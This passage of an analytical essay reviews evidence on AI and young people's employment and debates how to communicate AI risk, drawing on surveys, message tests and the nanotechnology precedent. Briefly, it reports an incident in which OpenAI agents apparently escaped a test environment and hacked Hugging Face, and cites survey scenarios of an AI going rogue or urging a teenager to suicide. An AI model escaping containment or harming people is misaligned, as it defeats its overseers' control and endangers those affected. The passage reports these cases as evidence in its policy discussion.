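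The spring 2026 results include no forecast of employment. The institute's separate study of economic effects asked about the labour force in 2030, but nobody can check those answers yet. Some prominent people have made claims that are easier to test. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, quote Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, who worried that the graduates of 2026 might face their highest unemployment rate in years. They also cite Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, who said he had expected AI to displace more workers by now than it has.

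### Young workers in American payroll records

The evidence that best supports the public's worry comes from ADP, an American payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed its records for 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how far language models could do or speed up the tasks involved.

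They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, and by about 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

The exception was workers aged 22 to 25. Their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young people in exposed jobs in 2022, there were 89 in 2026, when there would have been 110 if those jobs had kept pace with the rest:

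1 − (89 ÷ 110) ≈ 0.19

The study's headline figure of 19 percent is the gap in young workers' employment between more and less exposed occupations, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, and most of the adjustment came from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more. By the same measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025.

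Brynjolfsson and colleagues give reasons to suspect AI. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to take over tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they use it to support their own work. Older workers in the exposed occupations showed no comparable gap, which is hard to explain if those occupations were simply in decline. Entry-level staff may be more vulnerable because they rely more on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which language models have learned, while experienced staff rely more on what they have learned through practice.

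They also say they have not shown that AI caused the employment gap. The gap shrinks when they account for the education that occupations require, and some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT. The firms in the sample are larger than average. In the summary of their update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers Has Widened to 19%*, they add that the gap is bigger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring now also depend more on how the researchers set them up.

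### Unemployment among graduates

Fairlie and Wu tested the worry about graduates. They used the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of households, to follow people aged 22 to 25 who had left education with a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, as new graduates look for work, so Fairlie and Wu compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers.

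The spike in unemployment that Fink feared did not happen that summer. Unemployment among recent graduates also did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without a degree. The official rate counts only people who have recently looked for a job, so Fairlie and Wu also added graduates who wanted one but were not searching. This raised the rate by almost two points, but they still found no significant increase in 2026. TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect on hiring* gives average unemployment rates of between 6.3 and 7.8 percent for the summers since 2022.

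The two American studies can both be right. In a group of 100 graduates, for example, ten might once have become junior programmers. If firms stop hiring junior programmers and those ten find work in shops and hospitals, they may be worse off, but unemployment stays the same. Payroll records would still show fewer young people in exposed occupations and more in the others.

The household survey also includes relatively few recent graduates in any month, so it could miss a modest rise. Finding no significant increase therefore does not show that there was no increase, and Fairlie and Wu do not claim to have ruled out larger effects later.

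### Remote work as a rival explanation

Many occupations that are exposed to AI are also easy to do from home. Software developers score high on both measures, and electricians score low on both. If firms became reluctant to hire junior workers they could not supervise in person, hiring would fall in the same jobs where AI might be expected to reduce it.

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) tried to separate the effects of AI and remote work on junior hiring. They assembled records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they looked at AI alone, a large increase in an occupation's exposure went with a fall of about five percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. Remote work alone gave about the same result. When they included both in one calculation, the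 effect of remote work remained and that of AI shrank sharply, often to a level that could be due to chance.

The two measures have a correlation of 0.77, so a calculation might attribute the effect of one to the other, especially if AI exposure is measured less accurately. Lambert and Schindler simulated this and concluded that the error in measuring AI exposure would have to be implausibly large to cause this.

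Other economists agree that remote work matters. A working paper by Joshua Mask, described in Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young job seekers* (2026), found no consistent negative effects in occupations exposed to AI. David Deming of Harvard told OPB, in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026), that junior hiring seems to have started falling about six months before ChatGPT's release. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that an AI explanation of the Stanford team's earlier figures was flawed.

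Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap they found persists when they control for remote work. They also say that young workers' relative position in exposed occupations had roughly returned to its pre-pandemic level by November 2022, so the later fall was new. The teams may disagree partly because they measured different things over different periods. Lambert and Schindler studied the junior share of new hires, with data that end in 2025, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted young people in jobs until June 2026. If AI began to matter only recently, the data ending in 2025 would show little of its effect. However, Fairlie and Wu's figures for 2026 show some link between graduate unemployment and remote work.

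### Results from other countries

If AI were cutting young people's jobs, similar gaps should appear outside the United States, and in some countries they do. Bertheau's *L'IA ne licencie pas (encore) les jeunes mais elle ne les embauche plus* (2026) reports a French study of permanent contracts, and Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) gives figures from Germany's ifo Institute. However, Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* covers a Canadian study with a different result.

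| Country | Measure, from 2022 to the latest data | Jobs more exposed to AI | Less exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Employment, ages 22–25 | −11% | +10% |
| France | New permanent contracts, ages 21–29 | −28.3% | −7.5% |
| Germany | Full-time employment, ages 20–24 | −14% | no figure |
| Canada | Hiring rate, ages 15–29 | from 3.2% to 3.0% | from 4.0% to 3.3% |

In Canada, hiring fell more in jobs with low exposure to AI than in those where AI might replace people. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the Canadian study, pointed to tariffs, immigration and over-hiring during the pandemic as other influences. The German figure for young people in exposed jobs is hard to interpret without one for young people in less exposed jobs. Across all ages, employment rose by 1.8 percent in Germany's most exposed occupations and fell by 6.4 percent in the least exposed.

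Infobae also reports that Eurofound, an EU agency, looked at all 27 member states and could not confirm that AI had hurt young people disproportionately. Eurofound sorted occupations by how much people in them used AI, while most of the other studies used what AI could in principle do. The two can differ a good deal. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Yale Budget Lab also found no clear sign that AI had affected employment.

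The *International AI Safety Report 2026* described the evidence as mixed in February 2026, with little effect on overall employment but signs of harm to junior workers and certain occupations. One study it cites found that after ChatGPT's release, demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24 percent. The later studies are largely consistent with that description. They make it more likely that fewer young people are starting careers in exposed occupations, but they don't establish how much of this is due to AI.

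### Expectations for 2044

So far, overall employment looks more like what the calmer experts expected, though employment among people starting their careers looks a little like what the public feared. The public was more likely than the experts to expect job losses in Pew's 2024 survey, but that question covered the next 20 years, and the payroll records to June 2026 cover about two of them.

The systems that could do the most damage to employment may not exist yet, so a slow start would not show that the worry was mistaken. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AI that could outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree such AI exists before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25 percent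 chance that it arrives by 2039 and a 50 percent chance by 2050. Multiplying each of these by the 80 percent gives a rough overall chance of 20 percent by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050. Pew's deadline of 2044 falls between those dates. A system that cost five times as much as a person would not replace many people at first, but it would probably become cheaper.

The number of jobs in 2044 will not by itself show whether AI reduced employment either. If the United States gains ten million jobs between 2024 and 2044 but would have gained 20 million without AI, the people who expected AI to reduce employment will have been right, even though employment grew. Economists will have to estimate how many jobs there would have been without AI, and they already disagree about the equivalent figure for young workers in 2026.

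If AI does reduce employment by 2044, a larger share of the public than of the experts will have given the right answer. Even a clear outcome on this one question could not show that the public had the better judgment, just as a weather forecaster's skill has to be judged over hundreds of days rather than one afternoon.

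## What the findings imply for presenting AI risk

Nobody can check Pew's 20-year forecasts until 2044, but campaigners, scientists and officials have to decide now which AI risks to talk about first. Some would begin with harms that people already feel, such as lost jobs. Others want specialists to explain dangers that few people have noticed, as the 2007 nanotechnology study suggested. O'Donovan and colleagues want less talk of extinction and more about the worries that researchers and the public share. Two scholars of innovation would involve the public before anyone has settled on a message. Experiments and polls have tested parts of this advice, but campaigners with a stake in the results ran several of them.

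### Starting from harms people already feel

*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), makes the fullest case for beginning with jobs and children. They want the public to demand rules on AI, including rules against catastrophe, and they think talk of extinction gets in the way. They argue that people avoid thinking about their own deaths. People also underestimate how fast anything that keeps doubling will grow, so warnings about rapidly improving AI sound exaggerated. And they pay more attention to risks they can connect to their own lives, such as a daughter being unable to find her first job, than to a takeover by machines, which nobody has lived through.

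In October 2025 the team showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three each on children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. The team wanted to find which messages would be most likely to make people act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk did worst overall, and worst or second worst in most demographic groups.

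This method ranks messages well, but it doesn't measure how strong any of them is. Respondents have to pick the most and least compelling of four messages, even if they would sign a petition after reading any of them or would never sign one at all. With only three messages per theme, one badly chosen sentence can also lower a whole theme's average, as happened to mental health with a line about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. The team's focus groups raise a further doubt, because participants cared a great deal about jobs but seldom saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

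Fears about runaway AI get more support when the question describes a specific accident. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) asked American voters when AI companies should face major fines or penalties. The survey came from the Institute for Family Studies, which has campaigned against a federal ban on state AI laws.

| What the AI did | Voters in favour of major penalties |
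|---|---|
| Persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide | 70% |
| Gave instructions to a terrorist | 70% |
| Went rogue and shut down a power plant | 69% |
| Caused a major error in a legal case | 58% |
| Gave a student wrong study help | 43% |

Voters were as ready to punish a company for losing control of its AI as for harm to a child. The question was about blame for something that had already happened, so the answers don't show that people expect AI to escape human control. But they suggest that existential risk did badly in the message test partly because it seemed remote and vague.

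The main objection to starting with jobs is that such a campaign might succeed without reducing existential risk. In the same survey, 76 percent of voters wanted a law that would make employers report layoffs caused by AI. That might help displaced workers, but it would do nothing to stop an AI system from escaping its developers' control. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that the commentator Anton Leicht argues a movement that tries to address everyone's concerns will end up dropping existential risk. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that the organised groups that turn up will shape the law.

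Neither man can prove his prediction, but the 2007 nanotechnology data give Leicht some support, since scientists who worried about lost jobs were no keener than others to regulate research. People who worry about jobs don't necessarily support safety rules. Campaigners for jobs and for safety can work together most easily on a measure that would serve both causes, such as requiring companies to test AI systems before releasing them.

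### Explaining risks the public has not noticed

People can't weigh a danger they have never heard of. In 2007 nanoscientists knew that hardly anyone had studied the safety of the new materials, but most of the public did not know this. Toxicologists later found real hazards in some carbon nanotubes. A speaker who had addressed only the public's existing worries would have talked about privacy and terrorism instead of the safety of the materials.

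Some people who warn of AI catastrophe think they are in a similar position. Jeffrey Ladish left the AI company Anthropic in 2022 and founded Palisade Research, which studies how AI can evade human control. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he later decided that the field had plenty of such research and needed people who could explain it to the public. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, rejects advice to talk about current issues instead of catastrophe. He writes that the campaign group ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little over a year, and that 112 have backed its campaign on extinction and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

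Those numbers show that blunt talk of extinction doesn't put off every politician. But nobody knows how many of the same lawmakers would have backed a campaign that began with jobs, so the numbers aren't evidence that blunt talk works better than the alternatives.

In March 2026, speakers at a Harvard event discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers of 89 people who filled in the same questionnaire before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20 percent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none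 raised it.

Newcomers also changed their minds most after Hart's briefing on nanotechnology. But the Harvard audience had chosen to attend, was already unusually worried, and had no comparison group. Attendees answered the second questionnaire straight after the event, so it can't show whether the change lasted.

The danger of extinction from AI is also familiar to many people. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters, 27 percent of whom thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction. Only 6 percent of all voters put AI among their top two issues. Since 25 percent of voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high, about 2 percent did both. So about 7 percent of the voters who thought extinction likely (2 out of 27) treated AI as a top issue, compared with 6 percent of all voters.

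These people had evidently heard the warning and said they believed it. They may think nothing can be done or that the danger is far off, or they may have used "likely" loosely. Whatever the reason, repeating the general warning to them would probably achieve little.

Specific facts may be more useful. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal Americans, who used dials to record their reactions to a script. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script replaced the warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment that July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that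 hosts AI models. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had sounded like guesswork in the first round now seemed plausible.

Engagious gives no figures for this effect, and it also changed other parts of the script. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, and it acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction. The incident may therefore not explain the whole effect. Still, the incident resembles the situation in 2007 more closely than general talk of extinction does, because specialists knew about a particular problem that most of the public had missed.

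### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that a few powerful voices dominate the debate about AI, and that this may alienate the public and discourage people from taking part. They want researchers and policymakers to work on risks "already of clear concern" instead of speculating about the future. Their survey found that AI researchers and the British public largely agree on the main harms, which gives the two groups a shared starting point. Even if a school secretary has nothing to add to an argument about superintelligence, she can say whether the software that sorts job applications at her school treats people fairly.

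The survey did not test whether talk of extinction alienates anyone. Other researchers have examined a related claim, that such talk distracts people from harms AI is already causing. A 2023 *Nature* editorial urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one version of the claim into two steps, that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, and that these draw effort away from addressing present harms. Either step could be wrong. For example, the release of ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear. In the essay *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk asks why people should not care about both kinds of risk.

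Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of catastrophe lowers people's concern about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read none. All participants then rated possible effects of AI. The table shows how the headlines about catastrophic risks changed ratings of immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The last column gives the probability of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested.

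| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
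| Impact if they happen | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happen | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If catastrophic headlines distracted people from AI's immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen, but only one of the seven changes was a fall. It narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level and did not appear in the larger third study. Based on the margin of error implied by the third study's figures, the headlines are unlikely to have lowered ratings of either likelihood or impact by more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. The headlines did raise ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, but participants still thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

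This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make individuals care less about bias or lost jobs. But people answering a survey can rate every risk highly, while a parliament with time for only one AI bill has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that the experiments don't settle what happens to funding, political agendas and regulators' attention. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* therefore goes too far in concluding from the study that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". In a University of Zurich press release, Gilardi himself says only that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

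The advice to begin with shared concerns would delay discussion of dangers that only specialists have noticed, such as the health risks of nanotubes in 2007, and people may come to harm before anyone else starts to worry.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political effects of today's AI could make other existential risks worse. For instance, if AI-generated misinformation left people unwilling to believe health officials, a later pandemic could kill more of them. If so, a speaker who begins with misinformation would already be talking about part of the existential risk.

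### Involving the public early

Maynard and Dudley (2023), in The Conversation, draw a different lesson from nanotechnology. Andrew Maynard co-chaired a federal working group on its health and environmental effects in the early 2000s, when the field faced protests and a bombing campaign against researchers. They think nanotechnology did well because people in the field listened to those who were not experts in it, including educators, activists and policymakers, and worked with them on partnerships and common standards. They complain that AI is more closed, since the White House gave priority to consulting company heads and Senate hearings favoured technical experts. They argue that people who don't understand the details of a technology can often understand its implications.

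In the process that Maynard and Dudley describe, the public could change specialists' minds as well as their wording. If warehouse workers told a panel of engineers that they feared constant monitoring more than dismissal, the engineers might have to study a problem they had not considered. When campaigners test messages, the public's reactions can change only the wording, because the campaigners have already decided what they want people to believe.

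It is much less certain that early involvement is why nanotechnology avoided a public outcry. Making Science Public says that the expected outcry never came "despite of (or because of)" all the work on public engagement, and there is no similar country without such work to compare. Much of the involvement was also among officials, companies, researchers and campaign groups. Nearly four years after Congress wrote broad participation into law, many Americans had still heard nothing about nanotechnology. The example is better evidence for consulting organised groups than for involving the general public.

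Early involvement also doesn't remove the need to decide which risks to mention first. Before a group of citizens can discuss AI, someone has to tell them what it can do and what might go wrong. Even a few paragraphs can influence people's answers, as Hart's briefing on nanotechnology seems to have done. Organisers can at least keep one side from settling the outcome in advance by having people with opposing views write the briefing together and letting participants call their own witnesses.

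### How far the comparison with nanotechnology holds

Nanotechnology and AI both came with promises of an industrial revolution, fears for jobs and a story about the end of the world. Experts were more hopeful than the public about the benefits of both. But people who speak about AI today have a different audience from the one nanoscientists had in 2007.

Most of the earlier audience for messages about nanotechnology had no firm opinion of it, but Toscano and Stone found that 36 percent of American voters see AI as a big threat and 35 percent find it concerning. Their question offered only four descriptions, so some of these people may have had no strong view. Still, many people now have firsthand experience with AI. About one in six American workers already used it in their jobs, according to a 2025 Pew survey that Trippenbach and colleagues cite. Short messages about nanotechnology worked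 mainly on people who knew little about it, so similar messages about AI will probably change fewer minds as more people use it.

Trust is another difference. In 2007 the public trusted nanotechnology's scientists more than regulators or the press. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, compared how Americans saw AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general between 2023 and 2025. AI scientists had the lowest overall rating, and the difference came from one part of the scale, the belief that their work causes unintended consequences. *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress* reports that 36 percent of Americans agreed that science in general creates unintended consequences and replaces old problems with new ones, while 29 percent disagreed.

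An AI scientist who warns of danger may therefore face listeners who already think her field is careless. Some may take the warning more seriously because it goes against her interests, while others may wonder why she still does the work. These results do not prove that trust in scientists has fallen since 2007, because the earlier survey compared scientists with officials and journalists. AI scientists could rank below climate scientists and still above regulators. Walter and colleagues also found that politics was much less closely tied to people's views of AI scientists than to their views of climate scientists, so a warning about AI has a chance of reaching both parties.

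Nanoscientists could also agree on their main message that nobody had done enough safety research, but AI experts argue in public about whether extinction is a serious possibility. Toxicologists could test a nanotube on mice, but no experiment can safely show whether a superintelligent system would kill everyone. Researchers can test parts of the argument, such as whether current systems try to get around restrictions, and experts might come closer to agreement on those parts.

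The lesson from nanotechnology that applies best to AI is to be specific about which uses carry which risks. World Economic Forum (2017) quotes a Greenpeace campaigner who regretted arguing about the "ology" instead of working out which dangers were real. "We probably lost ten years because of this," he said. Two nanotechnologies, long, rigid nanotubes and the titanium dioxide in sunscreen, turned out to have very different risks. "AI" similarly covers software that ranks job applicants, chatbots that befriend children and agents that can break into computers. A listener could reasonably fear one of these and welcome another.

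### When the persuasive message is not the accurate one

Message tests measure which wording persuades people, and false claims sometimes persuade as well as true ones. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) includes an example political video that begins, "Within 5 years, AI is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs." The firm had tested how much more than 1,000 videos raised support for Democrats, and populist videos about AI raised it more than those on other topics.

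ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) objects that the 75 percent figure has no credible basis. ITIF is a think tank sympathetic to the technology industry, but the economists' forecasts support it on this point. Even in the "rapid" scenario, the forecasts that Karger's team reported put the fall in labour force participation at about one worker in 23 by 2030. Higher unemployment would add to that, but the total would still be far below three in four. Blue Rose does not report how much the false figure contributed to the video's effect. The same script also promised guaranteed jobs, income and health care, and those promises may account for most of the effect.

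True stories can mislead too. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend accounts of present-day harm, such as the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots, because people judge how common something is by how easily they can recall an example. They say such stories help to make AI a political issue "regardless of how common they may be". A parent who hears one may conclude that the danger to her own child is much greater than it is. Anyone who tells such a story should say how often these deaths happen, or admit that nobody knows. Anyone who cites the attack on Hugging Face should take similar care, because it is strong evidence that AI agents can escape a test environment and do damage, but weak evidence that they could exterminate humanity.

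Selective good news has the same problem. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, ran an experiment with 2,142 Americans. People who read positive messages about AI's effect on the environment became less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for AI-enabled technology. This result also casts some doubt on the earlier survey finding that perceived benefits don't affect support for regulation. A company could reduce support for regulation without saying anything false, by talking about cleaner energy and leaving out the electricity its data centres use.

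Speakers have to choose what to say first, and there is nothing wrong with choosing something listeners care about. The choice is a mistake if it gives listeners a false belief about how likely or how bad a harm is. Hoes and Gilardi mention a much-quoted survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction at 5 percent. One campaigner could say that half of these researchers saw at least a one in 20 chance of disaster, and another that the typical researcher thought disaster very unlikely. Both would be right, but an audience needs to hear both statements, and also that experts disagree widely and nobody has a record of accurate predictions about extinction.

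The philosopher Alfred Nordmann set a useful standard during the early debates about nanotechnology. Making Science Public quotes him as saying that communicators should judge what is plausible "in light of ongoing trends rather than radical novelty" and be prepared to defend their credibility. The 75 percent claim does not meet this standard. A speaker could instead say that employment of young Americans has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, and that economists disagree about how much of the fall AI caused. That is less frightening, but a young person can use it when choosing a career.

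The first part of Nordmann's standard suits warnings about job losses better than warnings about extinction. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone is predicting something radically new, and current trends can support only part of the case. Hiding that belief would be dishonest, so the speaker should state it and say where the evidence ends and speculation begins.

Speakers who are honest about uncertainty may lose some of their audience's attention. Samuel, Diedericks and Derrick (2020), in *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI*, interviewed 18 researchers who thought people should see AI as an uncertain and unexciting tool. Some found this hard to convey because their audiences could be less interested in uncertainty. But campaigners may not need to exaggerate. In its first round of focus groups, Engagious found that people supported all six policies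 it proposed whether or not they worried about catastrophe. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll by an advocacy group, also reports that support for oversight held up across different question wordings.

Speakers should also be open about their motives. John Sherman, a campaigner whose main concern is existential risk, told Transformer that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination", meaning issues such as children and data centres. He may well care about those too, and it can be honest to raise both kinds of concern in one speech. But suppose he asked a town meeting to support compulsory safety tests for advanced AI and talked only about local jobs. The tests might do little for employment, and people who had backed them to protect their jobs would have reason to feel cheated. If he also told the meeting that he wanted the tests because he feared AI could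 kill everyone, some people would leave, but the rest would know what they were supporting.
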